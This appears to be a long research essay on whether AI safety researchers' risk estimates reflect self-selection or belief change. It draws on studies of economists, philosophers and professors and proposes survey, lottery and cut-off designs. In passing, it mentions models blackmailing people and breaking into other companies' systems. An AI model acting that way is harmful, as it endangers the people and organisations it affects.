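Safety researchers could underestimate or overestimate how much their views have changed. Suppose a researcher put the risk at 10% when she entered the field and puts it at 25% now, a rise of 15 points. If she thinks of herself as someone who has always taken AI seriously, she may remember her original estimate as 20%, and the work will seem to have added 5 points. If she believes the field's adage that people worry more the more they think about it, she may remember her original estimate as 2%, and the work will seem to have added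 23 points. Gates's interviewees had the same problem when they judged, months later, whether an hour's conversation had changed their beliefs.

The survey of the effective altruism community run by the research group Rethink Priorities also relies on respondents' memories of their past views. In 2019, about four in ten respondents said they had changed which cause they prioritised since joining. Slightly more than half of those had moved towards the long-term future, the category that includes AI risk. These results suggest that a good deal of belief change happens after people join, including among those who joined for other reasons.

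But people can switch their cause priority to AI because few others work on it, without thinking the danger any greater than before. The survey also misses people who lost interest and left. And effective altruists admire changes of mind, so they may remember more of them than they made. Jenner's readers, for example, praised him just for keeping track of how his views changed.

### Which changes people write about

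A post about changing one's mind is more interesting than one about keeping the same view, so published accounts may overrepresent researchers whose views changed. Suppose that among 1,000 researchers, 100 become more worried, 100 become less worried and 800 don't change their views. If one in ten of those who changed writes about it and one in a hundred of the others writes about not changing, there will be 20 accounts of change and 8 of unchanged views. About 71% of the accounts would describe a change, although only 20% of the researchers changed.

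The audience also affects which changes of view get attention. Alarm makes news, as the resignations did. Worry is normal on LessWrong, so readers there want an explanation when someone becomes less worried, which may be why LawrenceC's and Jenner's posts found interested readers. Counting published accounts therefore can't show whether increases or decreases in worry are more common.

How researchers describe a change of view also depends on when they write. In *How my views on AI changed every year 2017-2024*, Guzey kept a year-by-year log of when he expected human-level AI to arrive, and counted roughly five changes of mind. He thought it was decades away in 2017–2019 and imminent in 2022–2023, and by 2024 he doubted that the concept made sense. If he had written about only his latest change of mind, a 2023 post would have described him becoming convinced that human-level AI was near,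 and a 2024 post would have described him losing that conviction.

### Checking accounts against old records

Some of these statements are easier to check than others. Jenner quotes a sentence he wrote 18 months earlier and compares his memory with private notes from the time. LawrenceC mostly guesses what he would have said in 2018, which is weaker evidence. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* (2026) gives better evidence by comparing one person's responses to the same list of 11 claims in two consecutive years. The resulting estimate rose from 3.38% to 17.42%.

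Even that comparison is sensitive to the discount the contributor applied for bias and other factors outside the model. In the first year, the claims alone gave 37.5%, and the discount then cut the odds by a factor of about 17. The later rise multiplied the odds by only 6. If the contributor had answered every claim as before but reduced the discount from 17 to about 3, the total would have risen just as much. The contributor says some answers did change, and a written worksheet at least lets readers see which ones.

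Leike says he has been optimistic about alignment for years, was nervous early in 2025, and was more optimistic than ever by January 2026. His account is worth checking in full because it includes these three claims about his past.

Jan Leike's statements from 2023 support the view that his optimism is long-standing. That July, on the podcast episode AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he discussed OpenAI's new plan to build a trustworthy AI researcher about as capable as a human one and use it to solve the rest of alignment, all within four years. He told 80,000 Hours the same year that the approach was "pretty likely going to work". He made essentially the same proposal in 2026.

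Outsiders can't check the nervous period directly, because the memo is internal. But models of that time showed the misbehaviour that alarmed him, and he was relying on a document as well as his memory. An optimist whose memory worked like that of Markus's respondents would have forgotten being nervous. He is more at risk of the Conway and Ross error, since he and his colleagues had spent 2025 fixing the problem and had a reason to remember it as worse than it was.

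His statements don't show whether he was more optimistic in 2026 than in 2023, because he attached no number to either. But comparing them does change which of the four patterns he fits. On its own, his 2026 post reads as if he had been worried and the work reassured him. Next to the 2023 interviews, it looks more like a return to his usual view after a bad year. Neither the post nor the interviews show what he thought before he entered the field.

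Even numerical estimates don't always make it easy to check whether someone's views changed, as Paul Christiano's record shows. On 25 March 2023 Astral Codex Ten (2023), a widely read blog, gave his estimate as 10–20%. Weeks later he published his own figures, which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out as diagrams. They included a 22% chance of an AI takeover. The higher figure may not reflect a change in his views, because 15 of those 22 points came from AI systems that humans build themselves and the rest from other routes to a takeover. The same beliefs can therefore give a figure inside the earlier range or above it, depending on which routes are counted.

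Christiano's words have also caused confusion. A commenter on Carlsmith's draft report notes that journalists concluded from the original version of a 2019 essay by Christiano that a sudden or violent AI takeover was fairly unlikely. Anyone who took their reading as his view in 2019 would think he had become much more worried by 2023.

He was already worried about AI when he warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of losing control very soon. When Daniel Filan (2021) interviewed him that December about why advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence, he had been doing alignment research since finishing his PhD in 2017. But "meaningful" could describe 15%, 22% or 50%, so we can't tell from the records whether he had become more worried.

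Researchers' future accounts of how their views changed will be easier to check where interviewers have already asked for numerical estimates. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer asked 17 safety experts a standard list of questions between March 2023 and February 2024, including their best guess at the probability of an existential catastrophe. Asking them the same questions again would give before-and-after answers that don't depend on memory. The first answers still wouldn't show what the experts thought before they entered the field, because all 17 already took the risk at least somewhat seriously.

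## How the same question was studied among economists, philosophers and professors

Other fields have better records of what people were like before they joined than AI safety does. Economics students give away less money than other students, most philosophers of religion believe in God although most philosophers don't, and American professors are well to the left of the public. Researchers have studied whether each field changed its members or attracted people who were already different.

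### Economics and selfishness

Most introductory economics models assume that people act only in their own interest. Critics have long worried that students who spend years with these models start to act that way themselves.

In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Frank, Gilovich and Regan had Cornell students play a prisoner's dilemma for real money. Two players each chose privately whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each got $2, and if both defected, each got $1. If only one defected, that player got $3 and the other got nothing, so defecting paid better whatever the other player did. Across 534 choices, economics majors defected 60.4% of the time and other students 38.8%. The difference nearly vanished in the version where players could promise beforehand to cooperate.

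To find out whether economics courses were responsible, the team first compared younger students with older ones in the versions without promises. Among students outside economics, freshmen and sophomores defected in 53.7% of choices, and juniors and seniors in 40.2%. Among economics majors, the figures were 73.7% and 70.0%. The gap between the two groups was 20 points in the early years and about 30 in the later ones. Taken at face value, two thirds of the final gap was there early on, and the rest appeared because defection fell less among economics majors than among other students. But the older and younger students were different people, and the younger majors had already taken some economics.

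The team also gave a questionnaire to two introductory economics classes and an astronomy class in the first and last weeks of term. It asked, for example, how likely students would be to return a lost envelope containing $100. Students' answers were more likely to become less honest over the term in the economics classes than in astronomy, and the shift was largest in the class whose teacher emphasized the prisoner's dilemma. Economists now call this kind of before-and-after comparison with an outside group difference-in-differences. The evidence is limited because it comes from only three classes, which the students chose, and the questions were hypothetical. Frank and his colleagues called their evidence on training "clearly less compelling" than their evidence that economists behave differently.

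Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, objected that games and questionnaires show only how students play and what they say. They left addressed envelopes containing cash in classrooms and found that economics students were, if anything, more likely to send them on. In their reply, *Do Economists Make Bad Citizens?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1996) accepted that field experiments and classroom surveys were ambiguous. They argued instead that economics teaches students to expect selfishness and that people who expect others to defect usually defect themselves, so anyone who denied an effect had the burden of proof.

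### Donations at Zurich and Washington

Frey and Meier (2003) conducted a much larger study at the University of Zurich, where every student had to decide each semester whether to add 7 Swiss francs to their fees for a fund that lent money to needy students, and 5 francs for one that supported foreign students. *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* uses the records of 28,586 students over five semesters, covering 96,783 decisions. The records included every student, so nonresponse could not bias the result. New students made their first decision before attending any lectures.

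| Stage of study | Economics students who gave | Other students who gave | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision, before any lecture | 68.0% | 72.8% | 4.7 |
| Basic stage (about two years, including the first decision) | 67.2% | 71.1% | 3.9 |
| Main stage | 56.1% | 69.9% | 13.8 |
| Doctorate | 61.3% | 60.6% | −0.7 |

The middle two rows alone don't show that studying economics made students much less generous. Students must pass an exam to enter the main stage, so the people in that row are a selected group. By then they have also split into political economists, who study economic theory, and business students. In the basic stage, future political economists gave in 73% of their decisions, slightly more than students in other subjects, while future business students gave in only 61%. Almost all the selection was therefore among the business students, who would go on to learn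 less economic theory.

To remove the effect of who was in each group, Frey and Meier compared each student's decisions over time. They used only the 7,129 students who had changed their decision at least once, because those who always or never gave can't show what changes a person's behaviour. Additional semesters of economics made no statistically significant difference to whether these students gave.

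That result is imprecise. Frey and Meier estimated that each semester of economics changed the log-odds of giving by −0.023 compared with other students, and the test statistic they report implies a margin of error of about 0.058 either way. Over eight semesters, a change within that margin could take a student's chance of giving from 70% to anywhere between about 55% and 75%. The study clearly shows that a gap existed on the first day, but it is weaker evidence that the training added nothing to it.

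Bauman and Rose (2011), in *Selection or indoctrination*, repeated the exercise at the University of Washington, where students could add $3 to their fees each quarter for WashPIRG, a left-leaning activist group, and another $3 for Affordable Tuition Now, which lobbied for lower fees. The study covered 8,743 students between 1999 and 2002, according to Bauman's newspaper article about it, *The Dismal Education* (2011). About 5% of economics majors gave to WashPIRG in a given quarter, compared with 8% of other arts and sciences majors. For Affordable Tuition Now, the figures were 10% and almost 15%.

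Bauman and Rose knew when each student had taken economics classes, so they could compare giving before and after. The classes had no significant effect on giving by students who became economics majors, but they reduced later giving by students who majored in something else.

So the same classes changed students from other majors but not economics majors. This is the reverse of the invented example of the 900 persuadable researchers, where the effect was on the people who entered the field. A study of only the economics majors at Washington would have missed the effect of teaching on other students.

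Bauman suggests that the majors may have "lost their innocence" before university. The Zurich study offers some support for this. Students from high schools with an economics orientation were 3.9 percentage points less likely to give, although Frey and Meier could not tell whether the schools had changed them or less generous teenagers had chosen those schools. The first day of university was an unusually good baseline, but studying economics may already have changed some students by then.

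The main weakness of the Washington study is that a drop in donations doesn't necessarily mean a drop in generosity. On *discuss my ny times op ed here*, a web page where Bauman answered his critics, he quotes the paper's warning that economics classes could reduce donations "not because students become more selfish but because they become more educated". A student could decide, rightly or wrongly, that WashPIRG's policies are misguided and stop donating without becoming less generous. The study measured the change in behaviour well, but it could not show whether the change was an improvement.

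### A semester of economics

The most recent study looked at preferences and political opinions as well as generosity. *Does studying economics make you selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2024) surveyed students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst at the start and end of one semester. Some were taking one of four intermediate microeconomics courses, and the comparison group was taking a nutrition course. Of 295 students, 207 completed both surveys, which included games for real money and questions about markets, regulation and immigration.

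In *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* (Girardi, 2024), the economics students began the semester with a far more favourable opinion of markets than the nutrition students, and they were slightly more right-wing and slightly less generous. Over the semester, the two groups changed by about the same amount, except that the economics students may have become less opposed to a harsh statement about restricting immigration.

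Slides from an earlier version of the study, also called *Does Economics Make you Selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2019), give an idea of its precision. The slides put the change on immigration at 0.33 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.13. A study with that standard error would usually detect a true change only if it was about 0.36 standard deviations or more. Only 46 of the 202 students in that version were in the nutrition course. The economics students were only slightly less generous to begin with, so the courses could have doubled the gap in generosity without the study detecting it.

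The students may also have been a poor group in which to look for an effect, because they had already taken introductory economics, where most of any effect might occur. A post on the blog sex-drugs-economics, *Does studying economics make you selfish?* (2023), adds that Amherst's economics department is known for unorthodox views. Students who choose it may be unusually hard to persuade to believe in self-interest, and its teachers may present even a standard textbook sceptically.

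Ifcher and Zarghamee's randomized experiment found a different result over a shorter time. They gave laboratory participants a brief economics lesson, and one that covered self-interest and strategy made their behaviour more self-interested in three of four games. Girardi and colleagues suggest in their slides that such effects may not last. Similarly, the Harvard audience's estimates of AI risk rose within an hour, while the forecasters who argued about AI for weeks hardly changed theirs. Nobody in either field has followed the same people from the short lesson to the long run.

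### Why most philosophers of religion believe in God

Because generosity is a disposition and a risk estimate is a belief about the world, philosophy of religion is a closer match for AI safety. Philosophers of religion differ from other philosophers on whether God exists, which is also one of the main questions in their field.

David Bourget and David Chalmers, who run the philosophy database PhilPapers, surveyed professional philosophers in 2009. They invited 1,972 faculty members, mostly at leading English-speaking departments, and 931 replied. Of these, 14.6% accepted or leaned towards theism and 72.8% atheism. Among the 47 who specialised in philosophy of religion, 34 (72.3%) were theists.

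If nobody's beliefs changed, theists must have been roughly fifteen times as likely as other philosophers to choose philosophy of religion. About 136 respondents were theists, and 34 of them, a quarter, worked on the subject, compared with only 13 of the other 795, or about one in sixty. The selection is similar in kind to that in case A, where selection alone produced the gap in AI risk estimates, but the factor there was forty. It is also much easier to believe that religious people would choose to study religion at such a high rate.

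Bourget and Chalmers repeated the survey in 2020 with a much larger group, and 1,785 philosophers replied. Theism was up to 18.9% and atheism down to 67.0%, and specialists in religion were again much more likely to be theists than their colleagues. Because the 2020 group was drawn from many more departments, the rise in theism doesn't show that individual philosophers had changed their minds. Neither survey included a question about what specialists had believed before they specialised.

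For *Religious Beliefs and Philosophical Views* (2018), the philosopher Helen De Cruz asked well over a hundred philosophers of religion open-ended questions about why they had chosen the subject and whether their views had changed. Many said they had chosen it because of their religious commitment, often to understand a faith they already had. Others had discovered it through a teacher or a course. A minority said they had moved between belief and unbelief during their work, more of them away from theism than towards it.

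If that pattern is typical, selection accounts for more than the whole gap. The work would on balance have made the specialists less religious, and they are still mostly theists because so many more theists than atheists entered the field.

De Cruz's evidence is weaker than the donation records. Her respondents volunteered and described their past beliefs from memory, which is subject to the distortions that Markus and Ross found. She had no comparison group of philosophers in other subjects, some of whom also lose or find a faith as they get older. She also couldn't reach people who had left the field. A philosopher who stops believing in God may lose interest in the arguments and move to ethics, so she probably undercounted losses of belief, the change she found to be more common.

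In *How Do Philosophers Evaluate Natural Theological Arguments?* (2016), De Cruz and Johan De Smedt asked several hundred philosophers to rate well-known arguments for and against the existence of God. Theists rated the arguments for God as stronger than atheists did, and atheists rated the arguments against as stronger than theists did. The philosophers' beliefs could have influenced their ratings, or they could have formed those beliefs because they found the arguments strong. Likewise, an AI researcher who finds the case for catastrophe weak could be a good critic of it or could be protecting a view they already held.

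### Professors' politics

In *Why Are Professors Liberal?* (2012), the sociologists Neil Gross and Ethan Fosse tried to explain professors' politics by differences that existed, or might have existed, before people became professors. They combined responses from 1974 to 2008 to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of the American public, and estimated how much smaller the political gap would be if professors resembled other Americans in characteristics such as education and religion.

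Four characteristics accounted for about 43% of the gap. Professors are more likely to have advanced degrees, to earn less than others with their level of education, to be Jewish, non-religious or liberal Protestant, and to tolerate controversial ideas. But the analysis doesn't show that 43% of the gap is selection and 57% is belief change. People may become more tolerant or lose their religion because they spent years at a university, so some of the 43% could be an effect of academic life. The remaining 57% could be selection on something the survey didn't measure.

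Gross and Fosse proposed that professorships are politically typecast, much as nursing is typecast as work for women. Because people know that professors tend to be liberal, liberal students can imagine themselves in the job, while conservative students rarely consider it. This would keep the profession liberal for generations even if no professor changed anyone's mind. AI safety could work the same way. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 2% may never ask whether the field has interesting problems, because it is known as a field for worried people.

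The General Social Survey data couldn't test that theory, because each person answered once. With Jeremy Freese, Fosse and Gross turned to a study that had followed American adolescents into adulthood. Students with liberal views were more likely to go on to graduate school, and most of the political difference between those who went and those who didn't was already there before graduate school. That is good evidence about who enters graduate school, but few graduate students become professors, and the study couldn't follow the later steps toward a professorship.

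Employers could also produce the pattern by turning conservatives away. Fosse, Gross and Joseph Ma tested part of this by emailing directors of graduate study as invented applicants, some of whom mentioned working on a Republican or Democratic presidential campaign. They found no significant sign that directors treated Republicans worse. But answering a polite email takes little effort, so a preference might still appear in admission or hiring decisions.

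Recent research on how professors affect their students has a stronger design. Baum, Endara and Paulson (2026) linked voter registrations to salary records from 33 state flagship universities and confirmed that faculty are more likely than the country as a whole to identify as Democrats. Then they used transcripts from one of these universities. The same course often has a Democratic instructor in one term and a Republican one in another, and which one a student gets depends largely on timing, so the assignment is close to random.

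Students were mostly liberal when they arrived and tended to choose courses taught by instructors who shared their politics. They became more liberal at university whatever they studied. But an instructor's party did not affect how students' party affiliation changed, and Baum and colleagues could rule out even small liberalising effects.

Students in engineering were moving left as well as those in the humanities, so a before-and-after comparison of humanities students alone might have led readers to blame their teachers for the shift. The study covers professors' influence on students at one university, so it provides little evidence about how a lifetime among colleagues affects the professors.

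### How often selection won

In every case with a usable early measurement, the difference was already there. The Zurich economists gave less before their first lecture. The Amherst students favoured markets before the semester began, and liberal students were more likely to continue to graduate school. Most of De Cruz's philosophers recalled already holding their religious views when they came to philosophy, which is weaker evidence of the same pattern.

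Selection therefore probably accounted for most of the gap each time, but nobody has calculated a reliable percentage. In Zurich the gap was 4.7 points at the first decision and 6.9 overall, which suggests that selection accounted for about two thirds. But the overall gap includes people at different stages, and some of the remaining third comes from which students passed the exam and which specialism they chose.

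The clearest results came from studies that recorded people's behaviour before the field could affect it, followed the same people over time and compared them with people outside the field. Frey and Meier's study is the best example, because the university recorded every student's decisions, whether or not the student cared about the research. Random or near-random assignment is even better for measuring the effect of teaching, as Baum and colleagues showed. The least reliable method was asking current members of a field about their past, and most of the evidence about AI safety researchers comes from this method.

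Treating these cases as a base rate is somewhat risky. There are only three fields, and researchers studied them partly because people had already accused those fields of indoctrination. The studies mostly measured exposure lasting a semester or a few years at the start of adult life. The studies of economists also had more statistical power to detect a gap between economists and others than to detect a small change in that gap, so they may have attributed most of the gap to selection partly because the changes were too small to detect.

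### Where the comparison with AI safety fails

Evidence about AI changes much faster than evidence about God or the proper size of government. Philosophers have debated most of the main arguments for theism for centuries, and a specialist is unlikely to learn anything in an average year that should change their mind. Someone who joined an AI safety team in 2023 has since watched models go from writing short programs to breaking into other companies' systems. Large changes of mind, whether from the work or from the news, are therefore more plausible in AI safety than in the other fields, and a baseline goes out of date sooner.

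AI safety is also a young field, and the people entering it have probably changed, whereas economics departments have taken in roughly the same kind of student for decades. When LawrenceC began his PhD in 2018, the field was tiny and obscure, with few jobs, so people had to care a great deal to choose it. It has since grown many times over, and large companies hire for safety teams. Someone can now join for the salary or the technical problems, as a Zurich student might choose business. Selection may have been very strong among early researchers and weaker among recent ones, so a result for either group wouldn't apply to the other.

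The largest difference is in why people join. People don't study economics to become less generous, and future chemistry professors rarely choose the job to express their views on taxes. But many safety researchers joined because they thought the risk was high, and a higher estimate gave them a stronger reason to join. Risk estimates should therefore affect who joins AI safety more than generosity affected who studied economics in Zurich, and the effect should be closer to the one in philosophy of religion.

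But safety researchers are trying to lower the risk that the survey asks about, whereas a philosopher's work can't affect whether God exists. If alignment research succeeds, researchers who were right to be worried should become less worried, as in Leike's account of the falling blackmail rates. If it keeps failing, they should become more worried. Either change would come from doing the work, and neither has an equivalent in the donation records or the PhilPapers surveys.

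## Study designs that could separate selection from belief change

Frey and Meier could answer much of their question because the University of Zurich had recorded the first decision each student made, before any lecture. Nobody has a similar record for AI safety researchers, so someone would have to create one or find another way to estimate what they would think if they had never entered the field.

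### What to ask

Every design depends on asking the same question in the same words each time. The general AI Impacts question is the natural choice, because thousands of AI researchers have answered it and it names AI as the cause. The question has no end date, so researchers could ask both the original and a version with "before 2100" added, without changing either wording during the study.

Surveys should ask people to type a probability instead of choosing a range. In the Harvard survey, the lowest of the seven ranges was "under 5%", so somebody who went from 0.1% to 4% would have ticked the same box both times, although their odds had risen about fortyfold. In log-odds, that is a change of 3.7, twice the distance between the AI authors' 5% and the summit's 25%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* acknowledges that a move of one range in the middle of the scale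 could mean a change of 20 percentage points.

The main analysis should use log-odds, with percentage points as a check. The analysts should choose the value that will replace answers of 0% before they see any data, then vary it to see whether the result holds.

Answers should also be anonymous to everyone except the people running the study, who need a code to link each person's answers over time. Anonymity matters more in a fellowship than at a lecture, because a fellow who hopes for a job has a reason to give the estimate that future colleagues would respect.

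Studies need a separate question about how important people consider AI risk, because they can give it a higher priority after learning how few others work on it, without thinking the danger is any greater.

Kestin and Soares asked separately how high the risk is and how important it is to reduce it. After their talk, the share of the audience who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. But 93% had agreed at least somewhat before the talk, which left little room for overall agreement to rise. A study could leave more room by asking how many of every 100 AI researchers should work on reducing the risk. At each follow-up, it could also ask participants whether they now consider the risk higher than before, more important to work on than before, both, or neither. Those answers rely on memory, so they can only serve as a check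 on the numerical answers about risk and importance.

A few participants should answer the same questions twice within two weeks. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% one week and 15% the next has probably learned nothing in between, so the size of these differences shows how large a change must be to suggest a real change in belief.

### How large a study has to be

The sample size a study needs depends on how much people's answers vary. If the log-odds of those answers are normally distributed, the quartiles are 1.35 standard deviations apart. The summit's quartiles of 14% and 50% then imply a standard deviation of about 1.3, and the AI authors' quartiles of 1% and 25% imply about 2.6. Applicants to safety programmes are probably closer to the summit attendees, so 1.5 is a reasonable guess for them. With that standard deviation, someone who starts at 15% would move to 27% with a shift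 of half a standard deviation, or to 20% with a shift of a quarter.

For a comparison between two randomly chosen groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the true difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance (80% "power") of detecting the difference if it exists. Half a standard deviation takes about 63 people per group, and a quarter takes about 251.

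If the work produced the whole difference between 5% and 25%, a shift of 1.85 in log-odds or about 1.2 standard deviations, a trial with a dozen people per group could detect it. A trial that small could therefore quickly rule out belief change as the whole explanation. The newcomers at Harvard moved by about 0.49 in log-odds, a third of a standard deviation, and detecting a shift of that size would take about 147 people per group.

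### Following people from first contact

The most complete design is a panel that starts when people first meet the arguments, such as at a student group's opening session. Researchers record everyone's risk estimate then and every year after, including people who never enter the field and people who enter and then leave. The initial gap between future entrants and everyone else estimates selection. The later change in entrants' risk estimates, minus the change among those who stayed out, estimates how much the work changed their beliefs.

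Comparing how risk estimates change among people who join the field and people who don't isolates the effect of the work only if both groups' estimates would otherwise have changed by the same amount. A news event that both alarms someone and leads them to join the field would break that assumption. Frequent surveys help because they show whether a person's estimate rose before they applied for the job or after their first months of work.

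Finding enough future entrants would be difficult in practice. If 1% of AI researchers moved into safety, a panel as large as the 2023 AI Impacts survey would include 28 of them. Applicants to introductory courses are a better source. If 5% of 2,000 applicants took safety jobs within a few years, the panel would have 100 entrants, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a starting gap of about 0.29 standard deviations (for example, 15% against 21%).

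People who leave the field are the most likely to drop out of the panel, and their answers matter most. MATS, a fellowship that places newcomers with mentors in AI safety research, surveyed its alumni in 2025 and received 123 replies. MATS warns that people chose whether to answer and that the replies lean heavily towards engaged and successful alumni. A panel with that problem would be distorted in the same way as the earlier example, where the average left out the calmer estimates of the 35 researchers who had left.

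Being in a panel might also change people's views. A student who has to estimate the chance of human extinction every year may start reading about it. Researchers can check for this by giving a random part of the group only the baseline and the last survey.

No one has published a panel that follows people as they enter AI safety. The closest is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly asks the same experts questions about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says this may help separate genuine changes of mind from noise. But the panel's members already have careers, so few are likely to enter AI safety while it runs. It is better suited to showing how much events change the views of people who aren't entering the field.

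### Drawing lots for places

A programme with more good applicants than places can allocate the places by lottery. The winners and losers then start out alike on average, in their risk estimates and in everything else, so a later difference between them is an effect of getting a place. This design doesn't require an assumption of parallel trends.

MATS had enough applicants in its summer 2026 intake to run a lottery. About 2,200 people applied, about 120 received offers and about 63 more went on a waiting list (MATS, 2026). Suppose MATS had offered places to its 60 strongest applicants as usual and drawn lots for the other 60 places among the next 123 people. The resulting groups of 60 and 63 would have been almost exactly the size needed to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. Detecting a quarter of a standard deviation would take four such intakes. If MATS recorded baseline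 answers and these had a correlation of 0.7 with later answers, about two intakes would be enough, because adjusting for the baseline removes roughly half of the variation.

Mentors want the best people, but MATS has found that it can't identify them very reliably. Information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows in three successive intakes. The ranking of applicants near the admission cutoff must therefore be largely noise, so choosing among them by lottery would do little to lower the quality of the fellows mentors get.

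A fellowship lottery would estimate the effect of an offer on borderline applicants, but not on the strongest ones, and it would miss whatever had changed people's minds before they applied. An introductory course is a better place for a lottery because it comes closer to people's first contact with AI safety, no mentor has to take on anyone, and applicants who aren't selected can start a few months later. The comparison would end when they start.

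Losers may also join a similar programme elsewhere. If 20% of them do, and 90% of winners take their place, participation differs by only 70 percentage points between the groups. The sample then has to be about twice as large (1/0.7² is about 2) as it would if every winner and no loser took part. Some losers may also turn against the field out of disappointment and lower their estimates, which would make the place seem to have raised the winners' estimates.

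Unequal response rates can make the result much less certain. Suppose 85% of the winners answer the follow-up but only 65% of the losers. To see how much the missing people could matter, a cautious analyst would discard winners' answers until the rates match, removing the highest answers in one calculation and the lowest in another. If the answers follow a bell curve, the result can move by 0.4 standard deviations in either direction, so an apparent effect of 0.5 could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. With response rates of 90% and 85%, the uncertainty falls to about 0.12 either way, so money is better spent on chasing replies than on recruiting more people.

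Nobody has published a study using this kind of lottery in AI safety. Careers advisers in the animal advocacy movement have run two, one of phone calls and one of a nine-week online course, and in both, attrition was higher in the control group than among the people who received help. The trials found tentative evidence that the advice changed career behaviour but almost no evidence that it changed attitudes. If fellowships worked the same way, they could turn people into safety researchers without making them more worried.

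### Applicants on either side of the line

If a programme doesn't admit applicants by lottery but does use a cut-off score, researchers can use a regression discontinuity design to compare applicants who just passed with those who just missed. The two groups are probably much alike, so a sudden jump in risk estimates at the cut-off would be an effect of getting in. The design estimates the effect on applicants at the cut-off, and it assumes that nothing else changes abruptly there and that nobody can adjust an applicant's score to move it across.

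The method has detected changes of belief among participants in Teach For America, which sends American graduates to teach in poor schools for two years. In *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes*, Dobbie and Fryer (2015) compared former applicants around the program's selection threshold. Those who took part became more racially tolerant, more likely to work in education, and more optimistic about the life prospects of poor children. A similar effect in AI safety would lower researchers' risk estimates, which a study could miss if it were designed only to detect increased worry.

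If scores are evenly spread, this design needs four times as many people as a lottery. The analyst has to fit a trend on each side of the cutoff and compare the two where they meet, at the end of each, where they are least certain. The design needs many more people when crossing the cutoff only raises the chance of taking part. At Teach For America, crossing it raised that chance by about 25 percentage points in the intakes of 2007 to 2013, which multiplies the required sample by another 16.

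| Design | People per group for half a standard deviation | People per group for a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery in which everyone does as assigned | 63 | 251 |
| Lottery in which the groups differ by 70 points in taking part | 128 | 513 |
| Cut-off that fully decides who gets in | 251 | 1,005 |
| Cut-off that raises the chance of taking part by 25 points | about 4,000 | about 16,000 |

Teach For America had more than 90,000 finalists in those years. MATS makes about 120 offers at a time.

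In 2026, MATS advanced roughly the top 600 applicants by score to its final stage, but mentors almost never ranked the lowest scorers among them. Comparing applicants just above and just below that cutoff would therefore reveal little about the fellowship's effect, because almost none in either group received a fellowship. About 100 mentors each ranked their own applicants, and those rankings determined who got in. An analyst could compare the last person each mentor accepted with the first one turned down, but on a short list those two can differ a good deal.

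Accepted and rejected applicants may also differ in worry. On the 2026 application form, applicants put AI risks in order, and MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15.1% of the applicants in the top fifth on this score and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. With thousands of applicants close to a cutoff, this wouldn't bias the comparison, because people just above and just below it would have similar views. With only a hundred, the analyst has to include people further from the cutoff, and among them the accepted applicants are more likely to have already agreed with MATS.

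AI safety programmes have not published a study comparing applicants just above and just below their admission cut-off. They could study careers this way with little effort, because they hold the old scores and former applicants' jobs are often public. Applicants' estimates of AI risk are harder to get, since rejected applicants have little reason to help. When one student programme surveyed its 30 best rejected applicants, 14 replied.

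### Staff who did not choose to move

Employers sometimes assign people to safety work regardless of their views on it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, starting in early April. Some pretraining and reinforcement learning researchers also worked on safeguards and security for a time. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

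If managers chose engineers for safety work based on their skills rather than their worries about AI, and few could refuse, researchers could compare the engineers who moved with similar engineers who stayed. The difference in their later estimates of AI risk would be an effect of the work on people who hadn't sought it.

Several things would weaken this design. Much of the work was ordinary computer security, which is quite different from alignment research, and the researchers who moved to safeguards were probably a smaller group. Colleagues who stayed behind knew that the company had judged the danger serious enough to stop building most new features, which could have alarmed them just as much. The effective sample is also smaller than the headcount. If teams of ten moved together and a tenth of the variation in estimates lies between teams, 150 people provide as much information as about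 79 independent ones. With a comparison group of the same size, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect is about 0.45 standard deviations.

Timing would have mattered most. Surveys in March and June would have measured the change before news of the Hugging Face attack reached everybody in July. Anthropic may have surveyed its staff on this, but it has published no results, and a survey now would have to rely on people's memory of their earlier views.

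Reorganisations also push people out of safety work. OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team and transferred its seven members, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. If colleagues keep each other worried, people who leave such a team against their will should lower their estimates of AI risk, but seven people are far too few to show this effect. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded a larger team, Preparedness, at the end of July, along with OpenAI's denial of it. On either account, the staff seem to have gone on assessing the same risks under different managers, so the reorganisation changed their colleagues more than their work.

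A new grant could also draw people into safety work regardless of their views. Gates's interviewees mostly considered whether they were free to start an alignment project and whether one was close to their current research, and money affects both. If a funder opened a grant to researchers in only one country, comparing all eligible researchers with all ineligible ones would avoid bias from who chooses to apply, provided that eligibility is unrelated to worry and the announcement itself doesn't change anyone's views. But if just 2% of eligible researchers switched to safety because of the grant, the average difference between the groups would be a fiftieth of the effect on those who switched. Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation on them would take about 157,000 people per group, so outside events are useful for this purpose only when they move a large share of the people they reach.

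### What people wrote before they joined

If nobody surveyed researchers before they entered the field, written records from that time can serve as a baseline. Many safety researchers posted on forums, made forecasts on public websites or filled in application forms years before their first job in the field. High estimates of AI risk in those records are evidence of selection, and any difference between those estimates and the researchers' current ones is evidence of belief change.

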